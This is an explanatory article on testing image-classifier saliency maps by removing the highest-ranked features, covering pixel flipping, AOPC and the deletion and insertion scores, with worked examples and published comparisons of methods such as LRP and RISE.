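# Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion, and descriptive accuracy: testing saliency maps by removing the most important features first

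## What a saliency map claims and how removing features tests it

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of an image mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Some authors call it a heatmap or a relevance map. It displays an attribution, which is a list of scores with one entry per input feature, and bright or red areas mark the pixels with high scores. A feature may be a pixel, a patch of an image or a word in a sentence. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same model and image.

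Removal tests are widely used to compare these methods. The tester removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. If the prediction depended on those features, the output should fall quickly. The test's name varies by field and variant. For images it is called pixel flipping, region perturbation, or deletion and insertion; for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency; and in computer security, descriptive accuracy.

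### One photograph and its scores

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested a classifier on a photograph of a pomeranian dog with a ball. The classifier was a convolutional network, a layered model that applies small learned filters across an image, and its top label for the photograph was "pomeranian". They slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the output at each position. The top label stayed the same at most positions. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

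A good attribution for "pomeranian" on this photograph would therefore give high scores to the pixels of the face. An attribution for "tennis ball" on the same photograph would have different scores, because the scores always refer to one chosen output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. The model is a function $F$ that turns $n$ input numbers into a value between 0 and 1, and the attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to $F(x)$, measured relative to a baseline input $x'$. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. For object recognition, they use an all-black image as the baseline.

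### Ways to compute the scores

The oldest method relevant here uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, rank pixels by the size of the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. The method called gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were zero.

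Both methods fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline input to the actual input:

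$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example this gives a score of 1, which is the whole change. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Other methods send a signal backwards through the network using special rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method runs the network's filters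 and pooling steps in reverse to project an internal activation back onto the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map of regions.

The remaining methods change the input and watch the output.

- Occlusion is the grey-square procedure: the score of a patch is the drop in output when something covers it.
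- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of image patches, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the scores.
- SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average, over all possible subsets of the other features, of how much the output changes when the feature joins the subset.
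- RISE sets parts of the image to zero in many masked copies and gives each pixel the average output over the copies that kept it.

Many of these methods are closely related. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input when the network is piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features, including occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE. Testing one of these 26 methods by removing features therefore repeats roughly the operation that produced its scores.

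### Why there is usually no answer key

A classifier is easy to grade because someone has labelled the photographs. Grading an attribution the same way would require knowing the true contributions of the pixels. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out that an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing these down, and the attribution was supposed to supply that understanding.

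Checking whether a saliency map highlights the pixels a person would expect is a bad substitute for removing features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For a husky in the snow, a map that highlights the animal would look more sensible than one that highlights the snow, but only the second would be right about the model. The researchers showed the explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing them, 10 students trusted the model and 12 named snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

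Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the two properties by their usual names, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, or on whether explanations help users perform better. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighted text had no bearing on how the model reached its answer.

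The same problem affects scoring a map by how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. The leaf may well have contributed to the label, but scoring the map against a box around the butterfly would count the highlighted leaf as an error.

If a model is simple enough to read, an explanation can be checked against the features the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than 10 words, and they knew exactly which words those were. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them on average. This is good evidence about LIME on small text classifiers, but the result may not hold for deep networks, where the features that matter aren't known in advance.

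Another way to judge attributions without knowing the correct answer is to argue from axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after concluding that no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the data. One of their axioms requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the flat example above. Another requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients satisfies both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, cautions that the proofs singling out Integrated Gradients each fix the type of attribution and the path in advance,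 so the method still rests on assumptions. Axioms also constrain the method in general, so satisfying them doesn't show how well a particular map fits a particular model.

### The removal loop

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Such a claim has a testable consequence, and Samek and colleagues describe a procedure for checking it, called pixel flipping.

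1. Compute the attribution for one input and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record its output.
3. Remove the top remaining feature by putting some replacement value in its place.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record the output again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no features remain, or until a fixed share of them has gone.
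6. Summarise the recorded outputs in a single number, such as their average.
7. Do the same for removal in random order and compare.

The perturbation curve plots the recorded outputs against the number of features removed. Removal is cumulative, so the output recorded after the tenth removal comes from an input that lacks all ten top features. Occlusion instead restores each patch before covering the next. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and reported a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution. They took the higher correlation as a sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful, though 0.254 is still weak.

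The test compares the attribution's order with a random order because almost any model loses confidence when enough of its input is removed. A falling curve therefore proves little unless the output falls faster than it does when features are removed in random order. When Samek and colleagues ran this test on the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP all beat random order by a wide margin.

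### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model with three inputs,

$$f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c,$$

with all three inputs equal to 1, so that the output is 1. Let removal mean setting an input to 0. The correct ranking is $a$, $b$, $c$. Removing $a$ takes away 0.5, removing $b$ a further 0.3, and removing $c$ the last 0.2. The reverse ranking starts with the least important input and falls slowly at first. For random order the table gives the average over all six possible orders.

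| Inputs removed | Correct order | Random order (average) | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

All the curves start at 1 and end at 0, so they differ only in between. A lower average means a better ranking. As expected, the correct order has a lower average than random order, and the reverse order has a higher one.

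With all three inputs at 1, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, and occlusion with zeros all give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on this model. Shapley values agree too, because a feature's Shapley value in a sum of separate terms is its own term, as Samek and colleagues note. The methods can give different rankings when the inputs differ. If $a$ drops to 0.2 while $b$ and $c$ stay at 1, the output is 0.6. The gradient still ranks $a$ first, although $a$ now supplies only 0.1 of the total, and removing features in that order gives outputs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Gradient times input ranks them $b$, $c$, $a$, which gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The second ranking scores better on the test because the output falls faster, and this result is correct if the question is what each input contributed compared with zero.

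The example is easy because the model is additive and zero means absent. Additivity means each input contributes the same amount regardless of which others have been removed. Zero means absent because setting $a$ to 0 deletes its term and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Disputes about removal tests arise when one of these conditions fails.

Additivity fails when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". A removal test can't distinguish between these results, because setting either input to zero brings the output to zero, so both removal orders produce the curve 1, 0, 0. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, the first removal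 leaves the output at 1 and the second brings it to 0, whichever input goes first. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of contributions as one of the assumptions behind using heatmaps as explanations, but they decline to endorse it.

The second condition fails for nearly every photograph. Black pixels can be part of the picture, and blackening a pixel that was already black removes nothing, even if the model relied on it. A photograph with many altered pixels may also resemble nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score could fall for that reason alone, though this is less of a concern with linear models. Testers have therefore tried many replacement values. Samek and colleagues, for example, used inpainting, which fills each gap from its surroundings. Even so, Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in their experiment. One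 photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog lost most of its score after 10 per cent of its pixels were removed, although it still looked almost intact to a person. Samek and colleagues concluded that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an input with small changes that mislead the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because a model's decision process is not directly observable and each substitute for observing it depends on its own assumptions.

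## The original tests: flipping digit pixels and perturbing image regions

Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion procedure was the forerunner of removal tests. It covers every position in an image in turn with a grey square, whereas the later tests use a saliency map to set the order of the changes.

Bach and colleagues ran such a test in 2015, in the same paper that introduced LRP, and called it pixel flipping.

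### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

They used MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy after a million training iterations. They had rescaled the pixels so that white was −1 and black was 1, which made the network more likely to use blank areas as evidence, as well as ink. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turned white to black and black to white. This works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to one of the two extremes. A mid-grey pixel, with a value of 0, would not change.

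In a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_d w_d x_d$, flipping a pixel changes the output twice as much as deleting it. Pixel $d$ contributes $w_d x_d$. Setting the pixel to zero removes that contribution, while flipping it reverses the contribution's sign and lowers the output by $2 w_d x_d$. Both operations rank the pixels in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't affect the test for a linear model. In a deep network, the two rankings may differ.

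In the main runs, Bach and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over the 983 fours and 1,011 threes in the test set. In the first run they flipped only pixels outside the pen stroke, starting with those LRP had scored highest. The prediction for the correct digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. This agrees with the LRP maps, which had marked the empty space on the left of a three as evidence for "three". Filling that space with ink closes the two loops of an eight.

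Next they flipped the highest-scoring pixels, whether on or off the stroke, and the prediction again dropped sharply. When they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, it declined very slowly. This contrast is the main evidence that LRP's scores separated pixels the network relied on from pixels it hardly used.

Bach and colleagues also tested the negative scores. For each three, they computed the map for the wrong answer "eight" and flipped the most negative pixels, the ones that counted against an eight. At some intermediate shares of flipped pixels, the network identified the threes as eights. The same test on fours, with the wrong answer "nine", was less successful. The prediction for "four" fell sharply, but the prediction for "nine" rose only moderately, and the images ended up as a noisy blob on top of a stick. This test is more demanding than the others because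 raising the score of one particular wrong class takes changes in the right places, while almost any damage to an image lowers the score of the correct class.

The results for the highest-scoring and near-zero pixels also held on average over all ten digits, when Bach and colleagues compared the correct class with whichever wrong class scored highest. For individual images, they flipped pixels in steps of 1 per cent, or about eight pixels, until the predicted label changed. Two images of a seven could change to different labels, because the nearest other digit depends on the handwriting.

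All these runs tested a single attribution method, LRP. They compared different parts of its ranking with each other, and its near-zero pixels with randomly chosen ones, so they did not show whether another method would have done better. Bach and colleagues called the analysis semi-quantitative and admitted that digits brought "a mild bias towards our method". They reasoned that a network can learn a geometric task like this one well, and that what it learns about digits may be closer to what people see than what it learns about complicated scenes. They offered pixel flipping as a starting point and left a universal measure of heatmap quality to future work.

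### Why an outline of the object is a poor answer key

The run on blank pixels also led Bach and colleagues to reject segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object, as the basis for evaluating saliency maps. For a digit, the object is the ink, so a map would need positive scores on the stroke and zero or negative scores everywhere else. A map that highlighted the gap on the left of a three would score worse, but highlighting the gap was correct because flipping pixels there changed the prediction.

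They expected the same difficulty with photographs, where a classifier may use an object's surroundings. Bottles can be evidence for a dining table, and sky can be evidence for an aeroplane even when the aeroplane is on the ground.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a mask also lacks detail. They compared a mask of a handwritten three with an LRP map of the same digit. The mask covers the whole digit evenly, including the strokes that a three shares with an eight or a nine, so it doesn't show what made the network choose "three". A map could therefore match the mask perfectly and still be useless as an explanation.

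The argument depends on the flips being a fair test of what the network uses. Flipping a blank pixel adds ink, so the prediction may fall because of the new stroke rather than the lost blank space. This hardly matters with digits, since the absence of a stroke is the evidence and drawing the stroke removes it. Photographs are harder because a colour pixel has no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may be a good mask for a flower but will not hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. They suggested that photographs might need a different mask for each category.

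### From single pixels to regions

Samek and colleagues took a different route and wrote a general version of the test that works for colour images with any replacement value. Their paper circulated as a preprint in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2017. They treat a heatmap as an ordered list of $L$ locations in the image,

$$\mathcal{O} = (r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_L),$$

where $r_1$ has the highest score and $r_L$ the lowest. Each location may be a single pixel or the centre of a small region. The test starts from the intact image and works through the list:

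$$x^{(0)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}, r_k\big) \quad \text{for } 1 \le k \le L.$$

The function $g$ removes the information at location $r_k$, for example by blurring it or replacing it with random values. MoRF stands for "most relevant first". Pixel flipping is the special case where every location is one pixel and $g$ multiplies it by −1.

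To turn the perturbation curve into a number, Samek and colleagues defined the area over the MoRF perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the network's score for the class, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images in the dataset. Each term is the drop in the score after $k$ removals. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero, and the sum divided by $L + 1$ is the average drop. If the score falls steeply early on, the later terms are also large, so a higher AOPC means a better ranking.

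In the three-input model $f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c$ from the previous section, removing the inputs in the correct order produces drops of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the AOPC is 2.3/4 = 0.575. Random order gives 0.5 on average, and reverse order gives 0.425. Each value equals the intact output of 1 minus the corresponding average output in the earlier table. Later researchers changed the formula in several ways.

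The formula uses only the order of the scores, not their size. An attribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the same AOPC as one of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, although they assign quite different importance to $a$.

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues defined the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), which goes through the same list from $r_L$ back to $r_1$. With a good map, the class score should stay close to its original value for most of this run and fall sharply only near the end. LeRF differs from Bach and colleagues' near-zero run when a map has negative scores, because LeRF then begins with the strongest evidence against the class. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. In the three-input example, it is 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15.

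### Three methods on three datasets

Samek and colleagues used their framework to compare LRP with two older methods, deconvolution and sensitivity analysis (their name for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps). They used two networks that other researchers had already trained, and did not change them. One was trained on MIT Places to recognise scenes, and the other recognised ImageNet's object categories. They tested the scene network on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene dataset, and the object network on 5,040 images from the 2012 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC2012).

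They divided each image into non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157 per cent of the image. At every step they overwrote the next region in the ranking with values drawn at random from a uniform distribution. After 100 steps, 15.7 per cent of the image was noise. They ran each sequence 10 times to average out the randomness, producing about five million altered images per ranking and dataset. They computed the heatmaps and recorded the scores for the label the network predicted, whether or not it was correct, so the test needed no labelled data.

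They chose noise so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. A carefully designed replacement might lower the score because of some peculiarity of its own.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random order, and sensitivity analysis came last. Samek and colleagues found the same ranking when they measured how well the heatmaps compressed as image files. On SUN397, the average PNG took 154 kilobytes for LRP, 166 for deconvolution and 183 for sensitivity analysis. They regarded a small file as a sign of a clean map that highlights only what matters. But file size doesn't depend on whether the map is right about the network, and a blank map would compress best, so this agreement adds little to the AOPC result.

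All the methods beat random order by more on the ImageNet photographs than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues attributed this to clutter. A crowded scene contains evidence for its label almost everywhere, so random removal also removes useful evidence, while a photograph of a single object has a background that the network doesn't need.

On SUN397, the curve for sensitivity analysis was even worse than the one for random order, while on MIT Places it was clearly better than random, at least over the first steps. The researchers attributed this difference to the network having been trained on MIT Places images, which left SUN397 images outside its training distribution. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in an image, and these responses may be close to arbitrary for images unlike those the network was trained on. They argued that LRP and deconvolution suffer less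 because they draw on more global features of the image. The explanation is plausible because the same network was used on both datasets, but the datasets may differ in other ways, and no further experiment isolated the effect of distance from the training data.

The same worry applies to the test itself, since every recorded score after the first comes from an image with squares of noise in it. Samek and colleagues knew this. In the appendix they write that an ideal replacement removes information without adding false structure, disturbing the image statistics or moving the image far from the data. They tried four replacements on SUN397:

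- uniform noise, as in the main experiment;
- noise drawn from a distribution fitted to natural colours;
- the average colour at that location over all images;
- a blur.

The network could still classify images after the blur or the average colour had replaced many of their most relevant regions. Both kinds of noise lowered the score much further and widened the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They also made the LeRF curve fall faster, so noise lowered the score somewhat even in regions with low relevance in the map.

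A further experiment showed that AOPC depends on the network as well as on the map. Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and computed the AOPC at different stages of training. It rose and fell with the network's performance. They took this to mean that a well-trained network picks up relevant structures and so yields more meaningful heatmaps. AOPC may also follow performance for a simpler reason, which is that it measures a difference between raw scores, and a more confident network's score can fall further. Either way, an AOPC from one network can't be compared directly with an AOPC from another.

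### Whether the test favoured its designers' method

LRP won the comparison, and all five researchers who wrote the region-perturbation paper had also co-written the LRP paper. Samek and colleagues addressed this by noting that LRP and the test rest on different assumptions. LRP follows a conservation principle, under which the pixel scores add up to the network's output. The test assumes that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, and it doesn't use conservation.

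Samek and colleagues added that the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage. They had designed LRP for yes-or-no classifiers, where an output of zero means complete uncertainty. The two networks in the experiment had learned to pick one class among many, and for them complete uncertainty corresponds to some positive score. They could have retrained the networks to suit LRP, but they preferred to use other people's networks unchanged. They also did not tune LRP's settings for the comparison.

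The formula supports the first argument, because AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling a map so that its scores add up to the output does not change that order. A team can still influence a result through its other choices. The appendix experiment compared replacement values using only LRP maps, and the criterion was the widest gap between the two curves. This favoured replacements on which LRP's ranking did well. Deconvolution or sensitivity maps might have led to a different choice.

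The treatment of signs probably mattered more. LRP's scores are signed, but sensitivity maps record only the size of the gradient, so a region that counts strongly against the class can rank near the top, and destroying it may raise the class score. Deconvolution discards negative evidence on the way back through the network. Samek and colleagues say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem, because it shows which changes would raise or lower the network's score for "car" rather than which parts of the image support that label. They also note that a small gradient-based change to a whole image can flip a network's label, but only if it moves in a very particular direction, while their test replaces local regions with noise in no particular direction. A low AOPC is therefore good evidence that sensitivity maps are poor at finding what supports a prediction, but weak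 evidence that they are wrong about what the network is sensitive to.

### Counting changed predictions

AOPC measures how far the score falls, not whether the decision changes. If a positive score means "yes", a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the answer, but the much larger drop from 5 to 1 doesn't. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported both the area and the fraction of removal sequences in which the prediction switched sign at some point. They also counted how many switched at each step. The count is easier to interpret than an area because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

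The model in this experiment was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that was still a common alternative to neural networks. It extracts many small local features from an image, summarises them in one long vector by comparing them with a statistical model of typical features, and passes the vector to a linear classifier. Bach and colleagues adapted LRP to this design and tested it on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. They replaced an image's local features with random ones drawn from the statistical model, so they did not need to invent replacement pixels. Removing features in LRP's order worked better than removing them in random order, but they tested no other order.

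After that check, they used the maps to measure how much each classifier relied on context. PASCAL VOC supplies a box around every object, and they divided the average score per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings. On the class "boat", the Fisher-vector classifier reached an average precision of 70.88 per cent, not far behind a neural network's 77.20 per cent. The neural network's maps put most of the relevance on the boat, while the Fisher-vector maps put most of it on the water below. A segmentation test would have counted the relevance on the water as an error in the map, whereas they treated it as evidence of how the classifier works.

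## Deletion and insertion: from a search for masks to a score for rankings

Pixel flipping and region perturbation both start from a finished saliency map. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) instead used deletion to produce the map. Its method searches for the smallest part of an image whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply, and that part is the explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used the name "deletion" for a score for finished maps, and added a second score called "insertion". The search and the scores are easy to confuse because later papers often call both "games".

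### The search for the smallest mask

A mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 deletes it, and values in between mix it with its replacement. If the replacement is an average colour $\mu_0$, the altered version of an image $x_0$ is

$$[\Phi(x_0; m)](u) = m(u)\, x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\, \mu_0.$$

Fong and Vedaldi also tried noise and a strong blur, and they used the blur for most of their results. In what they called the deletion game, the program looks for the mask

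$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)).$$

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes, and the second is the score that remains for class $c$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily deletion counts. Deleting the whole image would lower the score but make the first term large, so the best mask deletes a small region whose removal lowers the score a lot.

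The preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)).$$

Here the first term counts what the mask keeps, and the minus sign rewards a high class score.

In the three-input model $f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c$, with all inputs at 1 and zero as the replacement, the deletion game removes every input whose weight exceeds $\lambda$, and the preservation game keeps those same inputs. Both games select $a$ and $b$ when $\lambda = 0.25$, and only $a$ when $\lambda = 0.4$. The result is a set of inputs rather than a ranking, so when it contains both $a$ and $b$, it doesn't show that $a$ matters more. The two games can select different inputs when inputs interact. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1 and a small $\lambda$, the deletion game has to remove both inputs, but the preservation game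 needs to keep only one.

The simple version of the search went wrong on real networks. It found masks that exploited quirks of the network, much as an adversarial example does. For a photograph of a cup, one mask added structured swirls along the rim. For another photograph, the mask left a pole in place and drew sharp artefacts in the sky. Noise and constant colours caused this more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi therefore changed the objective to

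$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau), m))\big].$$

The new middle term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, so a mask full of swirls or speckles gets a higher penalty than a smooth one. The last term averages the class score over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image, so a mask that works only in one exact position gains little. They also searched over a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which they enlarged and blurred before applying. They ran 300 steps of gradient descent per image on GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

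Because the mask is an edit to the image, anyone can check it by running the classifier on the edited image. A competing method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring a box there raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the training images for that label, and spoons seemed more common in them than jars.

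They also compared their maps with those of other methods. They thresholded each map, drew the tightest box around what was left, blurred the inside of the box and ran GoogLeNet again. On average, the boxes that reduced the score by 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent were smallest for their own maps. This was already a removal test for finished maps, but the result is unsurprising because their method searched for small regions that lower GoogLeNet's score when blurred.

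### Two scores for any finished map

Petsiuk and colleagues dropped both the search and the target reduction. Their scores need only a ranking of the pixels, so they apply to a map from any method.

| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | The original | A blurred copy of the original |
| Each step | Set the next $N$ highest-ranked pixels to grey | Restore the next $N$ highest-ranked pixels |
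| Final image | Uniform grey | The original |
| Recorded output | Probability of the predicted class | Probability of the predicted class |
| Score | Area under the curve (AUC) | Area under the curve (AUC) |
| Better | Lower | Higher |

Their algorithm sets deleted pixels to 0. Image networks usually receive normalised pixel values, for which 0 is the average colour of the training data, a grey rather than black, as Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

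The horizontal axis is the share of pixels changed, so both areas lie between 0 and 1. In the three-input model, the correct order gives a deletion curve of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.4. The earlier average for this curve was 0.425 because an average gives the two end points full weight, while the area gives them half. Insertion from an all-zero start gives 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with an area of 0.6. Random order scores 0.5 on both.

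Deletion uses the same order as Samek and colleagues' MoRF test, and insertion corresponds to their LeRF test run backwards. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also notes this equivalence.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because restoring pixels onto a plain one can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch on grey for a balloon. Blurring avoids such sharp edges, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This differs slightly from removing information, because the sharp edges of grey patches may lower the score on their own.

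Blurring also leaves some evidence in the picture, so an insertion curve often starts from an image for which the network already rates some classes as more probable than others. Wagner and colleagues measured this in several networks using the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which for 1,000 classes reaches its maximum of 6.91 when all are equally probable. ResNet-50 had an entropy of 5.09 on an all-grey image and an average of 3.22 on heavily blurred photographs.

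The step size $N$ isn't fixed, and later papers use different values. *Why do These Match?* (2019), a study of image-similarity models, changes 1 per cent of the pixels per step. *Poly-CAM* (2022) takes 224 steps of 224 pixels. Wagner and colleagues used steps of 0.25 per cent for the first quarter of the image and 1 per cent after that. According to the documentation of Xplique, a software library from the French research programme DEEL, the number of steps and the share of the image removed can change the score drastically. The problem is worst for very large images. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), the evidence can occupy less than 0.01 per cent of the image, so with equal steps the first step removes all of it and the curve can't show whether the map ranked it first. The paper proposes measuring the area with the share removed on a logarithmic axis.

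The original definitions are still in use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates them, setting deleted pixels to zero and starting insertion from a blurred image. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) calls the two metrics standard but scores its own maps by removing and restoring whole shapes.

### RISE and three competitors

Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores on the ImageNet validation images to compare their own attribution method, RISE, with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion with a 64 by 64 pixel window. They drew RISE's random masks on a 7 by 7 grid, then enlarged them smoothly.

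| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column, and the order of the other three was the same throughout. The margin was clear except for deletion on VGG-16, where RISE beat LIME by 0.0034 and RISE's results had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

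In the comparison, RISE used 8,000 masked images per photograph on ResNet-50 and 4,000 on VGG-16, while LIME used 1,000, so part of the gap between their scores may come from the number of masked images. The table also has no row for a random pixel order, so a deletion score of 0.12 is hard to judge.

Insertion scores were better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but deletion scores were worse for all four methods. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the values were better for ResNet-50, which they expected because it is the better classifier. Wagner and colleagues also found worse deletion scores on ResNet-50 with their own method and attributed them to its higher probabilities. A more confident network starts its deletion curve higher, which increases the area under the curve. Deletion scores, like AOPC values, are therefore not comparable between networks.

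### How the scores came to be called games

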